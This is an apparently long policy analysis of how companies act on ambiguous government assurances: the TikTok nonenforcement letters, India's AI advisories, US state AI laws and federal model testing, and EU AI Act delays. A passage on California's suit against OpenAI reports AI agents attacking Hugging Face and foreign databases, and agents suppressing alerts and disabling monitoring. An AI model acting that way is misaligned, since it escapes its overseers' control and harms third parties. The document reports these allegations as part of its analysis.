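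Apple and Google acted only after they received a release, a statement giving up the government's right to sue. They had not acted on the president's order or on a letter declaring their conduct lawful. The release may have persuaded them, but the same letters also covered more apps and were signed by a confirmed Attorney General, and political pressure had had three weeks to build. The dates don't show which of these mattered, although the speed of the companies' response suggests that Bondi's letters contained roughly what they had asked for.

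The letters rest on three legal claims:

1. The president had decided that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and the law is "properly read" not to infringe on those powers.
2. The Attorney General controls the government's litigation, and may therefore settle claims in ways that limit what the executive branch can do later.
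3. Only the Attorney General can enforce this law, so the department would intervene in court to protect that exclusive authority.

Only some companies received a release. The table covers the letters that the department made public, all from 2025.

| Company | Dates of letters | Did the department give up its claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Google | 30 January, 11 February, 5 April | Yes, for conduct up to 19 June |
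| Microsoft | 30 January, 10 March, 5 April, 8 April | Yes, up to 5 April |
| Amazon, T-Mobile | 10 March, 5 April | Yes, up to 5 April |
| Digital Realty | 10 March, 5 April | The release names Amazon by mistake |
| Fastly | 30 January, 5 April | No |
| Oracle, Akamai, LG | 5 April | No |

Microsoft's letter of 5 April omitted the release it had received in March, but another letter three days later included the release again. Digital Realty, a data-centre company, received a letter in which the department gave up its claims against Amazon, apparently because somebody had reused text from another letter. Such errors matter little while the government is friendly, but a company might have to rely on the exact words in court years later.

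### Why the hosts moved before the app stores

Oracle and Akamai took the greatest legal risk with the weakest written assurances. They resumed service after a campaign assured them they could, and the letters made public do not release legal claims against them. They may have had other assurances that remain private.

The hosts may have been bolder than the app stores because they had less to lose. Their possible fines were no smaller on paper, since the law bases fines on the number of users who reach the app because of a violation, and TikTok could not run without its hosts. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Akamai's shares were worth less than $20 billion, so a $20 billion fine would have ruined it just as an $850 billion fine would. Apple was worth more than $3 trillion and could have lost far more. This explanation fits Oracle less well, since it was much larger than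 Akamai.

Caution also had milder consequences for the app stores than for the hosts. When Apple and Google removed TikTok, existing users could keep using the app but could not update it. If the hosts had kept refusing service, TikTok would have stayed offline for everyone on the day Trump took office. Oracle also had a commercial interest in TikTok. It tried to buy a stake in 2020 and became a part owner in 2026.

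*Can Apple and Google Rely on Trump's Promise Not to Sue* (2025), a Dorf on Law blog post written while the two companies were still waiting, infers from their delay that they thought the legal danger was serious. Both have excellent lawyers, and by holding out they risked annoying a president who might punish them over something unrelated. The inference is reasonable, but Oracle and Akamai could afford good lawyers too. All four companies may have received much the same advice but faced different consequences for following it.

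Accepting the assurance made the companies dependent on the government in a new way. Rozenshtein points out that a president who can revive enforcement at any time holds an enormous threat over them and could use it to demand loyalty on other matters. Rozenshtein also expected the companies to continue once they had resumed, because stopping would not remove the liability they had already built up.

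### Whether the letters bind a later administration

The Dorf on Law post considers ways a company might hold the government to the president's order. A contract normally requires an exchange, and the companies had given nothing in return. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone has relied on it to their detriment, but a federal appeals court has limited that rule to cases where the government acts like a private business, which it does not do when deciding whether to enforce a ban. A more general appeal to fairness would have to overcome *Heckler v. Community Health Services*, a 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to protect a health provider that had relied on wrong advice about Medicare payments. The post acknowledges that the answer is uncertain.

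Bondi's letters went further than the order. Price (2017), in *Reliance on Nonenforcement*, found that courts sometimes protect people if an official told them their conduct was lawful, but rarely if the official only promised not to prosecute them. McHenry and Bondi declared that the companies had broken no law, which on its face puts the companies in the better-protected group. But Price also argues that courts should be much less generous to sophisticated businesses than to ordinary citizens, and that well-advised companies should never be able to rely on a reading of the law that no agency could reasonably adopt.

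Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that Bondi's reading is of that sort. Courts can read an ambiguous statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional conflict, but this statute is clear and permits only a single 90-day extension. In the main modern case where a president's foreign affairs powers prevailed over a statute, the Supreme Court confined its ruling to the power to recognise foreign states and their borders. The Constitution also expressly gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Rozenshtein concludes that a later administration would probably not be bound.

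The releases of 11 February are also weak because a settlement normally ends a dispute over something that has already happened, and most of the period they covered still lay ahead. Price argues that officials may overlook completed violations but may not excuse future ones. Savage's *New York Times* report, *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show*, quotes the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith making a similar objection. Recent presidents had used their discretion aggressively, but had not suspended a whole law or excused violations in advance. The Obama administration, for example, shielded some immigrants from deportation but did not claim that this made their presence lawful.

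Federal law generally gives the government five years to sue for civil penalties, so an administration that takes office in January 2029 would have about a year left to act on the earliest violations. It would have little political reason to sue Apple for keeping a popular app available, and a court could impose far less than the maximum penalty. The risk the companies took therefore looks sensible, even though their legal protection is weak.

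### The sale and the lawsuits

Trump repeatedly extended the 75 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, a summary of a court challenge, he allegedly granted five extensions before approving a sale on 22 January 2026 to investors that included Oracle. ByteDance kept 19.9% of TikTok, according to MacTech's *Apple is blocking US users from downloading ByteDance's Chinese apps* (2026). The law applies at a foreign stake of 20%.

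Tan and another software engineer, who own shares in Alphabet and Meta, challenged the extensions and the sale in March 2026. They say ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and runs TikTok's shopping and advertising operations (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok's US Entity*). Their lawyer argues in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026) that this is the "operational relationship" the law forbids. The government replies that they filed too late and that shareholders cannot sue over harm to companies they invest in. In July the appeals court left these objections to the judges who will hear the whole case, which was still pending in November. No court has yet ruled on the Justice Department's letters, and a ruling on the sale might not settle whether a later Attorney General could fine Apple or Google.

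The government's release also does not cover claims by a company's own shareholders. Perera (2025) reports in *Alphabet Investor Sues Company For TikTok Docs* that an Alphabet shareholder asked a Delaware court in June 2025 for the company's records on its compliance with the ban.

Apple has since become stricter about ByteDance's other apps. In March 2026 MacTech, citing *Wired*, reported that Apple was blocking US downloads of ByteDance's Chinese apps, even for people with valid Chinese accounts. heise online's *ByteDance apps from China blocked in US Apple Store* suggests that Apple may be trying to comply with the same law. Apple has not explained the change. The released letters covered these apps only until June 2025, so a company relying on such assurances without a current one would have reason to follow the statute again.

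### India's two advisories

In February 2024, weeks before a general election, a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the answer caused a political row. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) and the law firm JSA's newsletter *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) both link the row to the advisory on AI models that the electronics ministry issued next. JSA's newsletter also links the new advisory to a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes.

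LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India* reported that on 1 March the ministry told "intermediaries" and "platforms" to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users under-tested or unreliable AI models. The ministry also told them to label such models, prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and report on what they had done.

The ministry left the key terms unclear. Indian law defines an intermediary as a business that stores or transmits data for someone else, such as a search engine or a social network, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). A chatbot that writes its own answers fits that definition poorly. The law does not define "platform", and the ministry did not explain what it meant by bias. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could have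 covered every model.

Two ministers then tried to narrow the advisory but described its scope differently. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister, wrote on X that it was aimed at "significant and large platforms" and would not apply to start-ups. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said that it was not binding and was meant for significant social media intermediaries, which the rules define by number of users. A large AI company with a popular chatbot but no social network would be covered under Chandrasekhar's description and exempt under Vaishnaw's, and the reverse would be true of a start-up with a very popular social app.

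On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the labels and the demands about bias and elections. The new version also told companies to ensure that AI use on their services complied with all Indian laws, whereas the earlier text had mentioned only certain content rules. It included neither minister's clarification, so AZB & Partners advised that the text still mattered to all intermediaries. Lawyers disagreed about the main change. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* describes the permission requirement as surviving for eight large intermediaries, while AZB & Partners and IPRMENTLAW (2024) describe it as gone.

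The advisories had little legal force. AZB & Partners considered the revised version non-binding because the ministry had worded it as a recommendation and had not issued it under any suitable provision of the Information Technology Act. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* adds that advisories still indicate how the government is thinking. Another reason for companies to take the advisories seriously was that the ministry had tied them to the precautions intermediaries must take to keep their legal protection from liability for users' posts, and had already suggested it might amend those rules to cover AI.

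### What developers did in India

Developers' most visible response was to object. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" on X, and start-ups complained that it would hold back innovation. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks after announcing it. AZB & Partners presume that industry concerns were the reason, but the ministry may also have realised that it lacked the legal power to require permission.

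On 12 March 2024, before the election, Google announced restrictions on the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. The non-binding advisory gave Google one reason to do this, but it had others. It had just paused Gemini's pictures of people worldwide after criticism of their historical inaccuracy, and Chandrasekhar had publicly accused it of breaking existing, binding content rules with the answer about Modi. In December 2023, before the row over Modi began, Google had announced similar restrictions for the American election, which suggests that it would have limited election answers in India without the advisory.

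No developer is clearly known to have withheld a model from India because of the advisory. This is weak evidence that the advisory had no effect, because the permission requirement lasted only two weeks and a company could have postponed a launch for that long without telling anyone.

In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) treats the quick withdrawal as a sign that the government could adapt. The same speed gave companies a reason to wait before building a process for seeking permission. In November 2025 the ministry published guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute. In February 2026 it amended its binding rules to require labels on AI-generated media. Neither text revived the other main demand, the general permission requirement. A developer that had started labelling its output in 2024 would have had a head start, but any work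 it had done on permission applications would have been wasted.

### A letter and a post

The American government promised not to enforce a binding law, while the Indian minister's post limited a request that was probably not binding anyway. The two statements therefore protected companies from very different risks. If a later administration rejects Bondi's letters, Apple could in theory owe hundreds of billions of dollars. A start-up would have faced an advisory with no fine of its own if India's ministry had rejected Chandrasekhar's post, and possibly a dispute over whether the start-up was still protected from liability.

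The post also helped the companies least likely to need it, since a ministry upset about Google was unlikely to target a start-up with few users. By Chandrasekhar's description, the permission requirement still applied to the largest developers, which the ministry was watching, until the revised advisory dropped it on 15 March. The American letters, by contrast, went directly to the companies that faced the fines.

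The form of a statement matters most when the law behind it is strong. Apple and Google would not act on a presidential order alone and waited for signed letters addressed to them, which they could show to a court or their shareholders. A start-up in India had only a minister's post, and Indian judges had ruled a year earlier that courts cannot attribute a minister's statement to the government. But the start-up had little reason to insist on a more formal assurance, since the advisory had little force.

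TikTok provides much stronger evidence of how assurances affect conduct, because the companies changed their behaviour within days of identifiable statements. But the case involves four companies under unusual political pressure, and an assurance was especially valuable because only the Attorney General could enforce the law. If state officials or private plaintiffs had also been able to sue, Bondi could have given up only the federal government's claims.

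## Case: Washington and the American states

State officials enforce state AI laws, so Washington cannot stop them from suing by sending companies letters like those it sent to Apple and Google over TikTok. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has therefore attacked those laws through the courts, federal grants and Congress. In May and June 2026 it also reversed itself several times on how far the federal government should review new models. Developers had to guess how long a state law would last, and whether a federal announcement would still hold a week later.

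### What an executive order can do to a state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so with a binding rule if Congress has given it that power. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. On its own it cannot repeal a state law, and a governor or state attorney general has no duty to follow it.

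Trump signed an order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full text, in which he complains of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He left preemption itself mainly to Congress and gave federal officials these tasks:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force that would do nothing except challenge state AI laws in court.
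- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and had to deny the states concerned part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
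- The FTC had to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress, leaving alone lawful state rules on child safety and on a state's own use of AI.

The condition on grants would produce something like the TikTok letters. A state that agreed would promise not to enforce its AI law during the grant, but the law would stay on the books. A developer that relied on the promise would have to consider whether the state could pursue breaches from that period after the grant ended.

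The order gave developers a reason to think a state's law might not last, but no defence if the state sued them. On the earlier figures, Larkfield, the invented hiring-software company, gains from light testing only when the chance of a fine is below 20%. Suppose a state punished every breach of a clear duty to test thoroughly, and a court striking down the law would cancel earlier fines. To expect a gain from light testing, Larkfield would then have to believe the law had a more than 80% chance of being struck down. The creation of a task force could hardly justify that estimate.

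### Colorado's AI Act

Trump's order named only one state law, the AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024. The act applied to AI tools that help make "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Developers and users of these tools had to take steps to prevent discrimination, but could use them to promote diversity. The act would clearly have covered Larkfield's software.

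The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but Colorado later moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the technology industry and Governor Jared Polis, who signed the Act, had wanted it revised since the day of the signing. In March 2026 Polis published a framework that would drop the Act's bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and focus on transparency notices.

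On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Both xAI and the department also argued that the Act violated developers' freedom of speech. The department had never intervened in a case about a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The Justice Department did not immediately tell Axios whether the intervention was connected to the Commerce Secretary's list of onerous laws, which had been due on 11 March.

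Weiser, whose office would have enforced the Act, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case because legislators might soon replace the Act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. The state could not investigate or penalise violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the Act.

This protection was much firmer than the order that failed to persuade Apple and Google in January 2025, because a judge granted it with the enforcing official's consent. But it would have ended soon after a ruling. A company that needed, say, six months to audit its software could not have finished in 14 days, so a cautious company still had reason to prepare.

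The legislature made the question moot within three weeks. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 Act will never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. The new law still covers a broad range of AI uses but requires less of companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers new rights. Legislators dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado's older civil rights law still applies, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it.

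Like New York City's hiring law, the new law depends on how much a tool counts in a decision, which outsiders can seldom check.

There is little public evidence of what the companies covered by the old Act did during the two years of waiting. Many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, but these warnings don't show that any company did so. The companies' visible responses were lobbying and xAI's lawsuit.

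Waiting would have been sensible for many of them. Suppose an orderly compliance programme begun in January 2026 would have cost Larkfield €1 million, and a rushed one begun in late May €1.4 million. Waiting would have been cheaper on average unless Larkfield thought the Act had more than a 71% chance of taking effect unchanged. The Act's start date had already moved once and the governor wanted a different law, so a lower estimate was reasonable. The rule was not yet in force, so a company that waited was not treating it as unenforced.

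Companies that prepared early could probably reuse some of their documentation, but the state's AI law no longer required part of their anti-discrimination work. By July, lawyers were telling companies to start again. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) advised them to check whether the new law covered them and begin building compliance systems.

### Washington's changing plans for testing models

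No federal statute required developers to submit models for testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested them under voluntary agreements. By early May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to the testing, according to Politico's *White House's 'lack of organization' has AI lobbyists fretting* (2026).

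That spring, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, led senior officials to consider going further. At meetings in late April, they told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans under discussion, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). One proposal was a government review of new models.

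In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering measures like the approval process for prescription drugs. The next day other officials assured companies that nobody had made a final decision, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, posted that the strategy was to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) interpreted the retreat as a sign that officials disagreed about what to do next.

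Seven lobbyists and policy advisers described the confusion to Politico. A senior technology lobbyist said "There is no clarity" and blamed factions within the White House. Another found Wiles's post somewhat reassuring but still could not tell what the White House hoped to achieve. According to an adviser, companies kept hearing different things about when an executive order would be ready, and had contacted the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser to give their views. Lobbyists have an interest in making new rules look chaotic, and these spoke anonymously. But Hassett and Wiles had publicly sent companies very different messages a day apart.

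Three of the lobbyists did not object to federal testing, as long as CAISI ran it and companies could refuse. Some companies were considering voluntary testing because they expected a mandatory system eventually, perhaps under a Democratic administration. Ethics teams similarly cite expected laws to obtain a budget.

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the following afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning.

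Fortune (2026) reported that the draft would have let developers give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the drafters had expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But Sacks told Trump, according to Fortune, that the system would act as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

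The length of the review mattered because developers release models often. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which six models came out. At that rate, if every developer took part for the full 90 days, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time. A 30-day review would cut that to about two, and would delay a participating developer much less relative to a rival that stayed out.

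Senior White House staff remained divided after the ceremony was cancelled. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), relying on Politico, describes three camps, one of which wanted lighter regulation so that American companies could compete with China. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group that wanted the order signed.

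Trump signed the order on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, but the period had shrunk to 30 days. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows that the 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so the government's head start may end well before the public can use the model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but cannot check the model against a published threshold as it can under the European Commission's guidelines.

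### Export controls after a voluntary order

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, dates Fable 5's general release to three days before the ban. The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the company switched off both models for everyone. It presumably had no quick way to check its customers' citizenship.

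The June order did not prevent this, because its disclaimer states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing requirement, and the Commerce Department was using different powers. But any developer that had taken the order as a general promise that oversight would be voluntary had misjudged the government.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that the administration would decide who first received its most powerful model, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The administration had pressed the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The same day, the administration relaxed part of its ban on Anthropic but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. Four days later it lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported. Fox Business'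 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its models is poor evidence that ambiguity leads developers to withhold them, because the company was obeying a direct order. Ambiguity had a clearer effect on what companies were willing to ask. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS, and an adviser described developers as "walking on eggshells". In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, a firm that asks a cautious regulator for permission risks only a refusal. These companies feared that asking could bring a penalty, so they had a reason to tolerate doubt that an official could have resolved quickly.

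Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". The known restrictions affected the newest models of only two developers, so he was exaggerating unless others were quietly holding models back. Little is public about which developers have since used the June framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both let the government influence who could use their models that month, but under pressure, so neither case shows that a purely voluntary invitation would have worked.

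Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, effectively blacklisting it. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability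 to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Because the rulings concern different laws, a developer cannot assume that winning against one designation will remove the other.

### How developers treated California's laws

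Despite Washington's opposition to state rules, several developers published new versions of their safety frameworks after California's SB 53 took effect, as they had before.

xAI went to court. On 29 December 2025, less than three weeks after Trump's order, it sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The law took effect three days later.

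AB 2013 combines rule ambiguity with enforcement ambiguity. It requires a "high-level summary" without specifying how detailed it must be, and the Institute for Law & AI noted that the Attorney General had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement. A developer could publish a few general paragraphs and wait to see whether anyone objected. xAI, however, objected to having to disclose the data at all. Clearer wording would not have resolved that objection, and explicitly requiring more detail would have strengthened it.

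In March 2026 a federal judge refused to halt enforcement because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to The American Bazaar. The case went to a federal appeals court, where lawyers were still filing briefs in July (*XAI LLC v Bonta*, 2026). In the same months xAI was suing Colorado and had agreed to let federal officials test its models. A company can evidently cooperate with one government while fighting another, much as the firms facing undecided climate rules used several strategies at once.

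In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating or contradicting the safety requirements of "similar democratic regimes". It had just announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which it said already contained many of the requirements that California was considering. The request concerned the cost of overlapping rules more than doubt about their meaning, since a developer can understand two sets of requirements and still object to the expense of complying with both.

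### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on two general laws. Section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of its Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning a danger or harm to the community.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that its conduct endangered critical infrastructure and the public. According to his office's complaint, the July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports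 that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

A developer could lower its exposure to the deception claim by promising less, much as it could under SB 53, but that would not help against the nuisance claim, which depends on the danger rather than on the company's public statements.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions.

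Some of Bonta's evidence comes from that openness. The complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A developer watching the case might conclude that publishing incidents invites lawsuits, just as a New York employer may fear that publishing a poor bias ratio will help rejected applicants sue. But withholding information is also legally risky, since Bonta treats OpenAI's secrecy as part of the case against it.

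At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when California filed. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it. The company faced demands from many states while federal policy was still unsettled.

### The search for a single federal standard

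Congress could end much of the dispute by preempting state AI laws, and the White House has repeatedly asked it to. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a preemption clause in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The White House sent Congress a preemption framework on 20 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) reported that lobbying on AI was already surging.

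In June, members of both parties circulated a draft that would set up federal AI governance and temporarily preempt certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The firm noted that both California and New York had been regulating the most capable models. Semafor reported that Republican populists such as Senator Josh Hawley did not want to give AI companies a victory, and that many Democrats preferred to wait for the November elections. Caleb Max, who leads an AI trade association, said a deal was "probably not going to happen".

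Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any preemption bill they pass would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Developers therefore have to prepare for Colorado's new law to take effect on 1 January without knowing whether Congress will displace it.

The effect of a federal preemption law would depend on its wording. If Congress preempted only state laws written for AI, California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI, because unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business. If the preemption were temporary, state duties could return when it expired, and a developer that had dismantled its compliance programme might have to rebuild it.

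## Case: the European Union's dates, regulators and withheld products

Colorado changed the start date of its AI Act and then replaced the Act. The European Union kept its AI Act but postponed the most demanding duties six days before they were due to apply to companies. Commission officials had said for much of 2025 that there would be no pause.

The Act applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models followed that August. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, were due in August 2026. Makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as machinery, had until August 2027. Larkfield, the invented hiring-software company, would have had to comply in August 2026.

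### No pause, then a delay

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The law firm Pinsent Masons names Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips among the companies involved. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML also pressed for a delay of years. The executives complained of "uncertainty", according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*, but they also wanted legislators to use the extra time to simplify the rules. The letter does not show how many of them would have accepted clearer rules that cost as much to follow.

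Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," he said, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). A reporter then pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had told Politico that week that the Commission would decide the following month whether to introduce a pause. She had also said that companies should have a year to comply once the technical standards were ready. Although he had just ruled out a pause, Regnier replied that he would "of course confirm" what she said.

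Other officials repeated the firm message. Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, insisted that the August 2025 deadline would stand, though CEPA's *The Washington Effect* adds that she was working on a package to ease the later deadlines. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told the European Parliament in September 2025 that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table".

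Eight weeks later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). The table shows when a company like Larkfield could have expected its duties to start, based on each signal alone.

| Date | Signal | Start date it implied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Regnier rules out a pause | August 2026 |
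| July 2025 | Virkkunen's interview | A year after the standards are ready |
| September 2025 | Volman rules out an "overall" moratorium | August 2026, unless the delay is partial |
| November 2025 | Commission's proposal | Some months after the Commission confirms that standards or guidance are ready, and December 2027 at the latest |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal | 2 December 2027 |
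| July 2026 | Amending regulation enters into force | 2 December 2027 |

Regnier and Volman had described the law accurately. The Commission cannot change a statute without the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and a partial delay is not an overall moratorium. But a company that took their words as a forecast was wrong by 16 months. The slow progress of the standards would have been a better guide, since companies needed them to know what the high-risk duties meant in practice. The reporter at the July briefing already understood that the standards would not be final until the summer of 2026.

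The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or guidance instead of setting a new date, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Companies could have been sure of the rules before they had to obey them, but could not have planned their budgets around a particular month. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies knew when they had to comply, even if the standards were not ready.

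August 2026 remained the legal deadline until the amendment became law. In February, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to pass the delay separately and quickly to avoid a "compliance cliff" (*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification*, 2026), but they kept it in the larger bill. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

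### Firms that prepared and firms that waited

*What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the proposed delay was slowing companies' spending on compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. Some member states were already discussing a retroactive fix in case the bill came too late. Waiting was a reasonable bet, because the Commission, many governments and much of industry wanted the delay. But if the Parliament and the Council had missed the August deadline, a company that had done nothing would have been in breach.

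Little public evidence compares the outcomes of firms that prepared early with those of firms that waited, but the new text does show how much of the early work kept its value. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), smaller companies may file simplified technical documents on a form the Commission will write. A small firm that had already prepared the full version can still use it, but did more than the law now requires. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff, in force since February 2025. Under the original text, companies had to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy as far as they could. The new text requires them to support its development and expressly does not require them to guarantee any specific level. A company that had tested every employee as a precaution did more than the new standard requires.

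Makers of products that contain AI now do not know which of the AI Act's duties will fully apply to them. The Commission may limit some duties where product safety law already protects people equally well, and it has until August 2027 to say which. These companies must comply from August 2028, so a manufacturer that starts now may pay for work the Commission later makes unnecessary.
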